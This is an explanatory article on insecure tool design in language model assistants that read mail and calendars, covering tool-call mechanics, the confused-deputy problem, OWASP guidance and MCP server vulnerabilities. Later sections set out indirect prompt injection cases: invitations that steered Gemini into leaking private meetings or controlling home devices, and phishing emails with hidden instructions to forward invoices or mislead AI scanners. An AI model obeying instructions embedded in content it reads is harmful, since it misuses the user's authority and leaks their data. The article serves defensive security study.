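# Insecure plugin and tool design in language model systems with calendar and email integrations

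## How an assistant reads mail and calls tools

A language model takes in text and generates more text, but it cannot send a message or move a meeting by itself. To build an assistant that can both answer a user and act for them, a developer puts an ordinary program, called the host application, around the model. The host application provides tools, which are functions it can run at the model's request, such as reading a message or creating a calendar event. The model supplies the tool's arguments, which are values such as a recipient or a start time. Insecure tool design means that tools act on these arguments without adequate checks. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, listed this weakness in 2023 as "insecure plugin design".

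Mailboxes and calendars make the weakness serious because people other than the user can put text in both. That text can reach the model when the user makes an ordinary request.

### One request from start to finish

On Monday, December 7, 2026, a user types, "Move my 3 p.m. meeting with Dana to Thursday and email her the new time." This walk-through uses tools that Google publishes for Gmail and Google Calendar. Dana, the addresses and the events are fictional.

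Along with the request, the host application sends the model a schema for every tool: a machine-readable statement of the tool's name, purpose, arguments and their permitted types. The tool that changes an event has 23 arguments in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. Cut down to four of them, its schema looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Updates an event on the given calendar.",
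  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "eventId": {"type": "string"},
      "startTime": {"type": "string", "description": "New start time"},
      "description": {"type": "string", "description": "Can contain HTML"},
      "notificationLevel": {"enum": ["NONE", "EXTERNAL_ONLY", "ALL"]}
    },
    "required": ["eventId"]
  }
}
```

The model never receives the code behind the tool. Under the division of labor in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model only produces a request in a fixed format. The host application carries it out and passes back the result. Here the model first has to find the meeting, so it proposes this call:

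```json
{"name": "list_events",
 "arguments": {"startTime": "2026-12-07T15:00:00",
               "endTime": "2026-12-07T16:00:00"}}
```

Nothing has happened yet. The host application reads the name and the arguments, adds an access token for the user's account, and sends the call to Google Calendar. The token travels in a header, apart from the arguments, and the model has no part in supplying it. Two events fall in that hour, so the result, shortened here, contains both:

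```json
{"events": [
  {"id": "evt_41",
   "summary": "Budget review",
   "description": "Go through the Q4 figures.",
   "organizer": {"email": "user@example.com"},
   "attendees": [{"email": "dana@example.com",
                  "displayName": "Dana",
                  "comment": "Thursday would suit me better."}]},
  {"id": "evt_42",
   "summary": "Product webinar",
   "description": "A tour of our new office chairs.",
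   "organizer": {"email": "events@vendor.example"}}
]}
```

The host application adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model matches Dana's name to the first event and proposes the move:

```json
{"name": "update_event",
 "arguments": {"eventId": "evt_41",
               "startTime": "2026-12-10T15:00:00"}}
```

A new start time is enough, since the tool keeps the meeting's length when only the start changes. Google also sets the notification level to all guests by default, so Google Calendar emails Dana about the change before the assistant has written a word to her. The message that the user asked for comes last:

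```json
{"name": "create_draft",
 "arguments": {"to": ["dana@example.com"],
               "subject": "Budget review moved",
               "body": "Hi Dana, we are now meeting on Thursday at 3 p.m."}}
```

The user never typed Dana's address. The model copied it from the calendar result.

This last call only creates a draft. The Gmail tools in Google's *MCP Reference* can search, read, label and draft mail but cannot send it, so the user has to open the draft and send it. The *Gmail MCP server* from Workato, an automation software company, does include a tool that sends an existing draft.

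After the draft comes back, the model proposes no more calls and writes the user a short confirmation. The user's one sentence led to three tool calls and four requests to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models. The application sends the request and the tool definitions, receives a call, executes it, returns the output, and receives either an answer or more calls.

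### Connectors and MCP servers

A connector, called a plugin in 2023 products, is the software that links an assistant to an outside account. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. A connector that offers its tools through this protocol is an MCP server. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host application sends the server a `tools/list` message and gets back the schemas. To run a tool, it sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments, much like the JSON above. The same Gmail server can therefore work with many assistants, and the developers of the tools may never have met the developers of the host application.

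Mail and calendar agents are now ordinary consumer products. Google Workspace's developer post *New* (2026) announced a public preview of Google's MCP server on May 1, and Google gives instructions for connecting its Gmail and Calendar servers to Claude. By September, Egbon's *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* (2026) had warned readers of the technology site Engadget not to let Claude send mail without their approval.

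### One text with many authors

Several people wrote the words that the model received while it moved Dana's meeting.

| String | Who wrote it | How it reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | Developer | Schema |
| "Move my 3 p.m. meeting…" | User | Chat message |
| "Budget review" and its description | User, on an earlier day | Calendar result |
| "Thursday would suit me better." | Dana, a colleague | Calendar result |
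| "Product webinar" and its description | Vendor, a stranger | Calendar result |

A single tool result carries text from the user, a colleague and a stranger. The JSON keeps their words in separate fields, so a conventional program could use the `organizer` field to treat the vendor's event differently. But the model gets the fields and their contents together, as text to interpret.

The tool schemas are also part of that text. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, which holds the developer's instructions. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a programming interface that likewise builds one system prompt from the definitions and whatever the developer has written. Tool results appear later in the conversation. In Anthropic's format, they arrive inside a message with the role "user", the same role as the user's own words.

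Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, put the arrangement into a formula. Write $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ for the texts that go into the model and $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ for its responses. The model draws each new response from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far, joined end to end:

$$r_{i+1} \sim M(\,\cdot \mid p_1 + r_1 + \cdots + p_i + r_i + p_{i+1})$$

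In the Dana example, $p_1$ holds the schemas and the user's request, $r_1$ is the call to `list_events`, $p_2$ is the calendar result, $r_2$ is the move, and $r_3$ is the draft. When the model writes the draft, its input still includes $p_2$, which contains the description of the office chairs. That description was irrelevant to the request, but it stays in the conversation until the host application removes it.

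Developers mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches models to give the developer's and the user's words more weight than a tool result. This is a learned tendency that no mechanism in the model enforces. A database, by contrast, can take a query and a customer's name through separate channels so that the name never runs as a command.

Garby and colleagues describe prompt injection as data that the agent was only meant to read but obeys as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation, but places instructions in content that the model reads for the user, such as an email, a document or an event description. Suppose a vendor sends a calendar invitation to a webinar and includes instructions to the assistant in the event description. The model would receive those instructions just before choosing its next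 tool call. It might well ignore them. If it followed them, the attack would look like an ordinary tool call with a different value, perhaps another address in the `to` field.

A schema does not catch a call that addresses an email to an attacker, because the attacker's address is valid. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's calls conform to the schema, and the draft tool in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail requires each recipient to be a valid plain email address.

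A developer also cannot simply stop tool results from influencing later calls. Garby and colleagues define an attack as a response that an earlier prompt has "unduly influenced", which leaves room for legitimate influence. The model needed the calendar result to get the event's ID and Dana's address, so $p_2$ had to shape $r_2$ and $r_3$. It is difficult to let a result supply a value without also letting it determine what the assistant does.

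### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for a program in this position, the "confused deputy", long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates users' code, was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users could choose the file where it wrote debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so its operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory.

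Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had its license, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost the billing information.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its license to write in SYSX, because it could not state which one it was using for a given file. He argued that checking for the directory name would refuse legitimate requests, and that checking for the billing file would leave every other sensitive file in SYSX exposed. He observed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the license. Something similar happens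 when a developer gives a sending tool to an assistant that has only summarized mail.

His story maps onto a mail assistant fairly well:

| Tymshare | Mail assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and host application together |
| Its license to write in SYSX | The access token for the user's account |
| The user who named the billing file | A stranger who writes a message or an invitation |
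| The file name | An argument, such as a recipient or event ID |
| The billing records | The user's mail and meetings |
| The operating system, which checked the license | Gmail or Google Calendar, which checks the token |

The mail service can't prevent this misuse because of how permissions work in the last row. Google says its servers inherit the user's own permissions. This keeps one employee's assistant out of another employee's files, but a call that a stranger provoked reaches Gmail with the same token as a call the user wanted.

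Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, and the compiler doesn't accept bare file names. The equivalent for mail would be a reply tool that is tied to one conversation and doesn't let the assistant freely choose the recipient. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, recommends capabilities for AI agents for these reasons.

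The assistant is a harder case than the compiler. One part of the compiler wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could specify which authority each part should use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. A model fills in the `to` field by the same process whether the user or the vendor suggested the recipient, and nothing in the finished argument shows which one did.

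### Why mail and calendars are a hard case

Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their mailbox by sending a message, or in their calendar by sending an invitation. The assistant then reads this text during its normal work. Google's tool for reading a Gmail message returns the full content by default. Its search tool returns the subject, the sender and a snippet of the body for each match, so even a search can expose the model to text from a stranger.

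Both accounts also hold secrets. Websites send password-reset links and login codes by email, so access to a mailbox can give access to the user's other accounts. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists fields for access codes, passwords and PINs in a calendar event record, along with the guest list and description. The tool that moved Dana's meeting returns the whole event when it finishes. If the meeting had a dial-in PIN, the model could have received it even though it didn't need the PIN to move the meeting.

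Unlike a weather tool, which has no private data and can't send messages, email and calendar accounts hold private information and can be used to send it to other people. The draft tool accepts attachments and blind-copy recipients. The calendar tool can add guests to an event and rewrite its description, and it notifies guests by default, so an assistant without a mail tool can still send text outside the company.

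Google warns developers about indirect prompt injection on the page that explains how to connect its servers. Among other precautions, it advises against asking the assistant to process emails or documents from unverified sources. That advice is hard to follow with a mailbox, where much of the content comes from people the user has never met. It would not have helped with Dana's meeting either. The user asked about one event with a colleague, but the assistant also received the vendor's text because the webinar was at the same hour.

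## Tool arguments that accept too much

If the vendor's event description did change what the model wrote in an argument, the tool's own code would be the next place to stop the call. OWASP's *LLM07*, the 2023 entry on insecure plugin design, says developers tended to give plugins free-text fields and skip validation and type checks because models could take in only a limited amount of text. That reason is weaker now that models handle tools with many separate arguments, such as Google's tool for changing an event.

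### Five flaws, moved into a mailbox

The entry lists five common flaws in general terms. The tools in this table are invented, one for each flaw.

| OWASP's flaw | A mail or calendar tool that has it | What a misled model could do |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters arrive in one text field | `mail_command` takes a single string, such as "find the March invoice" | Turn a search into a deletion |
| A configuration string can override settings | `send_message` accepts the address of the mail server to use | Send the user's mail and login to another server |
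| The tool accepts raw SQL or program code | `search_archive` copies a `filter` argument into a database query | Read other employees' mail |
| The system checks who the user is, but not whether they authorized this plugin | `delete_event` runs for anyone who has signed in to the assistant | Delete meetings for a user who agreed only to mail access |
| The tool treats all model output as the user's own words | `forward_message` sends as soon as a call arrives | Forward a message because an incoming email said so |

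`mail_command`, `send_message` and `search_archive` accept more than their developers intended. Stricter arguments would fix much of that, but `forward_message` would be unsafe even with a perfect schema, because its code carries out every call as if the user wanted it.

An address argument can let an attacker's text in as well as let data out. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a weather plugin accepts the weather service's base address as an argument. An attacker who gets the plugin to use a different address can feed their own text to the model. A calendar tool that subscribes to any feed address would have the same problem.

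OWASP gives seven remedies, and the main one is strict, typed parameters with range checks. A calendar tool could then reject an event with 5,000 guests. Where a tool needs free text, OWASP recommends a second layer that parses the text into typed calls. Two other remedies refer developers to OWASP's checklists for input validation and for web interfaces. Another is to test plugins thoroughly by scanning the source code and probing the running program.

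The other three limit the damage when a bad argument gets through. A plugin should have only the functions and privileges it needs, and the user should confirm any action by a sensitive plugin. The plugin should also identify itself with credentials that show a request came through it and not directly from the user. A mail service could then apply stricter rules to an assistant than to a person clicking "send". The credentials would still not distinguish calls the user wanted from calls a stranger provoked.

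GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Agenticmail/Mcp package* (2026) describes a mail package whose MCP server, when run over HTTP, accepted tool calls without authentication and forwarded them with its own master key. Anyone who could connect to the server could use tools that were supposed to require the key. The same kind of flaw let users of Hardy's compiler write in SYSX through the compiler's license.

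### What became of the entry

OWASP's 2025 list has no entry for plugins. Most of the subject moved to *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers tools, skills and plugins under the term "extensions". It attributes the harm to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

OWASP's main example is a mail assistant. A developer wants to summarize incoming email and picks an extension that can also send it. A malicious message then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP suggests an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only scope, or a rule that the user must review each draft and press "send". All three are designed for a model that sometimes produces bad calls, and they limit what those calls can do without inspecting their arguments.

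The entry still covers some argument checks. It advises developers to sanitize inputs and avoid open-ended tools, such as those that run any shell command or fetch any web address. It also asks for "complete mediation", in which the system behind the tool checks every request against a policy instead of leaving the decision to the model. A separate entry, "Improper Output Handling", covers model output that a program uses without enough scrutiny. Because tool arguments are also model output, both entries are successors to the old plugin entry.

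OWASP (2026) released its latest top 10 list of security risks for language model applications on August 3. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts excessive agency third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and improper output handling last. Excessive agency has risen from sixth in 2025, while improper output handling has fallen. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also puts excessive agency at "now number three". OWASP considered real incidents as well as expert opinion when it ranked the risks. But the list covers every kind of language model application, and in MCP servers specifically, most of the published flaws are still old-fashioned failures to check an argument.

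### When the argument becomes code

A tool usually builds a query, command or request and passes it to another program, which interprets every character by its own rules. If the tool's code pastes the argument directly into that text, the other program cannot distinguish the argument from the rest.

If a `filter` argument is inserted into a database query, the wrong characters could remove the condition that limits a search to the user's own mail. Databases can accept values such as a name or a date separately from the query, which prevents this, but a whole filter condition has to run as part of the query. The developer therefore has to replace the raw filter with arguments such as sender and date.

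Arguments inserted into command lines can cause the same problem. Positive Technologies' *Apple · Ios Simulator Mcp Server · CVE-2025-52573* (a CVE number is the public identifier of a software flaw) describes a server that lets an assistant operate a simulated iPhone. Its tool for tapping the screen took coordinates, a duration and a device identifier. Before version 1.3.3, the server added these to a command and passed it to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A model misled by prompt injection could therefore make the computer run a different command. A numeric type would have prevented this for the coordinates, but the device identifier is text and needed another check.

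Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) mcp-server-siri-shortcuts shortcutName Command Injection Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) describes a server that runs the user's Siri shortcuts by name and passed the name to a system call without validating it. A shortcut can have almost any name, so checking the argument's type would do little, but the server could have compared the name with the user's shortcuts. The vulnerability is less severe than it sounds, because an attacker already needed to be able to run code on the machine.

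File paths have caused security problems in at least two mail servers. The Gmail tool in mcp-google-workspace, an open-source MCP server, let the caller choose where on disk to save an attachment. According to VulDB's *j3k0 mcp-google-workspace 1.0.0 Arbitrary File Write* (2026), a helper called `validateSavePath` worked out the full path but never required it to be in an approved folder, so the server would write the attachment anywhere its own process could write. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10277* identifies the same missing check. This kind of flaw is worse in mail tools because a stranger can send the attachment and so control what the file contains.

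The project has a patch. *CVE-2026-10277* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw at only 2.1 out of 10.

The second case is more surprising because the argument looks harmless. The `message_ids` argument in Mail-mcp-bridge should contain only message identifiers, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7386* (2026) reports that a manipulated value could lead to path traversal, meaning that the server could reach a file outside the intended folder. The maintainer fixed the flaw in version 1.3.4. A schema can correctly declare a message ID as a string without showing a reviewer that the server will use it to find a file.

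In email tools, this problem can occur in the message headers. These are the lines at the start of a message that give the sender, recipients, subject and so on, and each ends with a line break. If a tool copies a subject into the message without removing line breaks, the text after a break can become a separate header, such as one that adds a recipient, and the user would see an odd subject at most.

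Two mail programs had this flaw in 2026. Plunk, an open-source email platform, did not clean sender names, subjects and custom headers, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34975* (2026). Nodemailer, a library that many programs use to send mail, generally cleaned header values but skipped one group of mailing-list headers because it treated them as already prepared, according to GitLab's *GHSA-268h-hp4c-crq3* (2026). Neither product is an MCP server, but a sending tool built on such a library inherits the flaw, and the text it sends now comes from a model that reads strangers' email.

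### Web addresses and request forgery

A tool that fetches a web address sends the request from the server, so it may be able to reach internal services that trust any request from inside the network, or the address where a cloud machine gets its credentials. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets the server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, describes five cases in which a server took an address, or part of one, from the agent and made a request without checking where it really led. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported the flaw to Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate (which makes a database for AI applications), the French government's digital directorate, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

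Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects assistants to company data, checked its input but was still vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, notes that the toolbox sanitized the parameters that users controlled. However, the client that made the request followed redirects without adequate limits. A redirect sends the client to another address, so the final destination might never have appeared in the argument. The client also did not check the IP address of its target. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10.

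Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a hostname resolves to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server connects.

JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allow-list, but the other fetched any address it received. According to Stanciuc, JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's changes introduced the flaw. Weaviate fixed its Google module so that it accepts only Google's own hosts.

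The same researcher, Syed (2026), advises developers in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* that servers must treat every tool argument as untrusted, because anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the arguments. He says servers should check the IP address when they connect and, by default, follow no redirects. He also wants the operating system to restrict where the server can connect, which would still work if the code's own checks failed. The document is one person's draft, not a standard, and expires on December 3, 2026.

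A newer case suggests that last precaution is sensible. On December 2, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) described a request forgery flaw in mcp-fetch-server, with a severity of 9.2. The flaw was in `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, two functions meant to prevent request forgery. Nobody is known to have exploited it.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and that teams with no shared code would keep producing it. The five fixes support his argument, though only Google's details come from a public advisory; he supplied the details of the others. The cases show that very different teams make this mistake, but not how often, because he chose where to look. A mail or calendar tool runs the same risk whenever it downloads an attachment from a link or subscribes to a feed. A separate risk is that even a request to an ordinary public website can leak private data in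 the URL.

### How common the flaws are

The largest collections of evidence come from automated scans of source code. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) examined 10,121 MCP servers containing 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. The researchers then reviewed 150 reports by hand and confirmed 124 of them (83%) in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky code. The scan produced about three reports for every ten tools, but the proportion of unsafe tools could differ because a single tool can account for several reports and some reports are wrong.

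Other scans report very different rates. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, though the study judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. These rates depend largely on what each scanner counts as a risk, so the confirmed sample in *Agent Smith in Action* is more informative than any of the headline percentages. That sample is still limited because, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out, source code cannot show how a running server is configured or whether it enforces access control.

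Published vulnerabilities are a smaller but firmer basis. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted 53 of them:

| Type | Cases |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Path traversal | 9 |
| Unauthorized access | 6 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL injection | 2 |

Forty of the 53 arise when the model calls a tool and fills in its arguments, and the rest arise earlier, when the tool is registered. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated a smaller set of 24 and also found mostly command injection, path traversal and remote code execution, with most cases rated high or critical. The two sets probably overlap. Both include only vulnerabilities that somebody looked for and reported, and command injection is fairly easy to recognize in code.

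Checking each tool separately also misses some problems that arise when tools are combined. *Agent Smith in Action* demonstrated chains in which one tool writes a file and another executes it, or in which browser tools together disclose a file from the user's computer. A mail server could similarly have one tool that saves files and another that attaches them to messages, though each might be reasonable on its own.

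### Well formed and authorized

Suppose that a developer has fixed all of this. Every argument has a type, the server keeps its files in one folder, and no text can slip into a command or a header. The user from the first example again asks the assistant to move the meeting and email Dana, this time with a tool that can send mail. The model might propose this call:

```json
{"name": "send_message",
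 "arguments": {"to": ["dana@example.com"],
               "subject": "Budget review moved",
               "body": "We are now meeting on Thursday at 3 p.m."}}
```

If the vendor's event description had misled it, it might propose this one:

```json
{"name": "send_message",
 "arguments": {"to": ["office@stranger.example"],
               "subject": "Budget review moved",
               "body": "We are now meeting on Thursday at 3 p.m."}}
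```

Both calls are well formed, so a schema check passes them both.

The user's request authorizes only the first call. To enforce this, the host application needs a rule that depends on more than the argument itself. In this case, it could require every recipient to be a guest at the meeting the user asked to move. Under that rule, it accepts the first call because Dana is on the guest list and refuses the second because the stranger is not. The message stays unsent even though the model has already been fooled.

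The rule works because this request is narrow. It checks only the recipient, so it would allow a message to Dana with someone else's confidential figures in the body. It would also be wrong if the user next asked the assistant to write to the webinar's organizer about the office chairs, because the correct recipient would then be the vendor, not Dana.

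## Invitations and messages that carry instructions

A recipient check runs after the vendor's text has misled the model. The model received that text through a read tool, a function that fetches events or messages and returns their contents.

### What an outsider can write

Part of each result comes from the mail or calendar service, and part is text that an outsider typed:

| Item | Text from outsiders | Values from the service |
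|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | Title, description, location, guests' comments | Event ID, the user's reply status |
| Email | Sender's display name, subject, body, attachment names | Message ID, time of arrival, results of sender checks |
| Shared document | Title, contents | File ID, the account that owns it |

Short fields are enough for an attack. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants mainly through invitation titles and email subject lines. A tool that returned only titles would still have delivered their instructions.

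An invitation can appear on the calendar before the user has accepted it. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. That option does little against a boss, a spouse or a former friend, all of whom Nassi and colleagues count as possible attackers.

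Deleting an email invitation may not delete the calendar event it created. Zorz (2026) reports in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* that email security companies warned in October 2026 of a sharp rise in attacks that use invitations. As the title suggests, the event can stay on the calendar after a filter quarantines the email. TechSpot's *PSA* attributes the warning to researchers at Sublime, an email security company, and describes the attacks as phishing. Their main targets are therefore people, but an assistant that reads the calendar receives the same events.

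Instructions can also arrive through app notifications. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later got instructions to Gemini through Android notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Fadilpašić (2026) reported this in June in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*.

### How one read affects every tool

The calendar result was still in the model's input, so an instruction in that result could also have influenced the email to Dana, which went through a different tool.

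Google had tried to keep Gemini's tools apart. In the design that Nassi and colleagues describe, a main model called the orchestrator plans the work and hands tasks to agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Each agent keeps its own context private, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. The agents' output weakens this separation, because a calendar agent has to report the user's meetings to the orchestrator, including their titles. If a stranger sent one of the invitations, the title they wrote enters the orchestrator's context and can influence which agent it starts next.

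That is how a question about meetings could lead to Google Home opening a window. In several of the demonstrations, Gemini made the harmful tool call only after the user had replied to its answer, so a check limited to the turn in which the calendar tool ran would have missed it.

### Fourteen scenarios against Gemini

The study covered three assistants: the Gemini web application, the Gemini mobile application, and Google Assistant running on Gemini. The authors used only their own accounts. They sorted 14 scenarios into five classes:

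| Class | What the outsider's text changes | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Answers in the current session | Abusive replies, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Saved memory, which carries over to later sessions | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | What the agent that read the text does with its own tools | Deleting or adding events |
| Automatic agent invocation | What other agents do | Opening windows, starting a boiler, switching lights |
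| Automatic app invocation | Which apps the phone opens | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user over Zoom, leaking meetings, leaking emails, a worm |

The authors argue but do not demonstrate that an attacker could use their spam technique to present a phishing link, and that the email leak could be extended into a worm, which sends copies of itself to the victim's contacts. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

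To score the risks, they adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact of a scenario is the worst of four ratings (financial, operational, safety and privacy), each on a scale from negligible to critical. Its likelihood $L$ is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker:

$$L = \frac{\text{equipment} + \text{expertise} + \text{opportunity} + \text{knowledge} + \text{time} + \text{interaction}}{6}$$

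A typical scenario requires a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2). The scores in parentheses average 2.5, and the paper classes any average of 2.4 or higher as "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the victim also has to enter their details.

A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk level. Opening the windows is a critical risk because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the user at home. Deleting an event is only a medium risk because the user can easily restore it.

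"Very likely" means that an attack is easy to try, because none of the six scores measures how often the model follows the instructions. The paper demonstrates attacks but does not report success rates.

The main result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the text lists ten such scenarios out of 14, which is 71%. The authors probably counted the Zoom attack twice in the higher figure because they carried it out both by invitation and by email.

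They also estimated how much risk would remain with five defenses in place:

- isolating agents from each other
- limiting chains of tool calls
- filtering inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- asking the user before an action that involves outside data
- comparing what the assistant does with and without that data

They judge that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), detailed knowledge of the defenses and several months. The likelihood score falls to 7/6 (about 1.17), which counts as "unlikely", and all the risks fall to between very low and medium.

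These are estimates, not test results. The "unlikely" range ends at 1.2, so one more point on any of the six factors would bring six scenarios back to high. Gemini's agents already had separate contexts when the attacks succeeded. The comparison in the last item would also raise false alarms. For example, if the user asks the assistant to email Dana, its actions should change when the calendar result is missing, because that result supplies her address.

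### Google's reply

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses. In a statement for the paper that June, Google listed more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers trained to detect injected instructions. Google says its own tests included the original attacks and many variations.

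The statement calls the techniques "theoretical", while the paper's subtitle calls the attacks "Practical and Dangerous". The subtitle is better supported, because the authors attacked products that the public was using and recorded the results on video. The attacks were theoretical only in the sense that the authors targeted themselves. The word also conflicts with Google's longer response, which credits the authors with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

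### Private meetings in a new event

Attacks through calendar invitations still worked after Google's changes. In January 2026 the security company Miggo published another, this time with the instructions in the event's description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then summarized the user's meetings for one day, including private ones, created a new event with the summary in its description, and told the user that the time was free.

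According to Miggo, the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar configurations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports "some" instead of "many", and neither source gives a count. Gemini had permission to read those meetings and the attacker did not, so this is another example of the confused deputy problem.

According to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026), Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the method worked despite the changes Google made after the 2025 study. Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but Miggo says it missed this one because the wording resembled a request that a user might make. Such a prompt is hard to detect because a sentence that is harmful from a guest is harmless when the user writes it. Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it, according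 to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

The system did not check the new event's description. It treated event text as harmless, as if only the user could read it, although guests and colleagues often can too. Putting private details there discloses them just as an email would. Google Calendar stores the sharing settings for events, so the tool's code could have compared who could see the private meetings with who could see the new event, then refused the call or asked the user.

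The reassuring answer in the chat made the leak harder to notice. Nassi and colleagues had recommended that assistants tell users about every operation they carry out. That notice has to come from the host application, which logs the calls it executes, because a misled model can leave an event out of its answer but can't remove it from the log.

### Hidden instructions in real phishing mail

Researchers staged all the attacks on Gemini described so far. Since at least 2025, criminals have also been sending emails with instructions for AI systems. *Threat Spotlight* (2025), by Barracuda, which sells email security, reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages that July.

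Many of these messages target security tools rather than mail assistants. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told AI security scanners to classify it as benign. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (June 2026) wrote that attempts to fool security tools made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing in real mail. If such an attempt succeeds, a phishing email gets through, but no tool acts on the user's account.

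Attempted attacks on assistants became easier to find in the second half of 2026. In August, *Вы видите приглашение, ИИ — приказ* (Antipov, 2026) covered a report from the security company Forcepoint on phishing invitations that contain instructions for AI.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by Barracuda on October 7, that targeted the reader and the assistant in the same email. The email contained a password-protected attachment and its password. If the person ignored the email, its hidden text could still make an assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain and had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal mail.

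Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing a summarizing assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. This attack works even if the assistant has no sending tool, because an employee reads the request in the summary and may trust the summary more than the original email. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) similarly explains that the attacker wants the assistant to present a fraudulent request as its own recommendation.

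*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime observed two weeks later, on October 22, in which attackers tried to get an assistant to use a tool. The attackers posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company and emailed invoices for around $88,000, usually to its financial controller. The emails contained hidden instructions for any agent that read the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF to an accounts-payable address, which appears to have been on the target's own domain. If so, a rule against outside recipients would not have blocked the message, and the accounts department would have received a false invoice from a trusted colleague.

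No public report shows that an assistant obeyed one of these emails. Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was. According to Trent, when Sublime tried the October message on several models, some omitted the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others identified it and advised reporting the email. A researcher who had seen a few dozen cases of hidden text aimed at spam filters in a single week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work."

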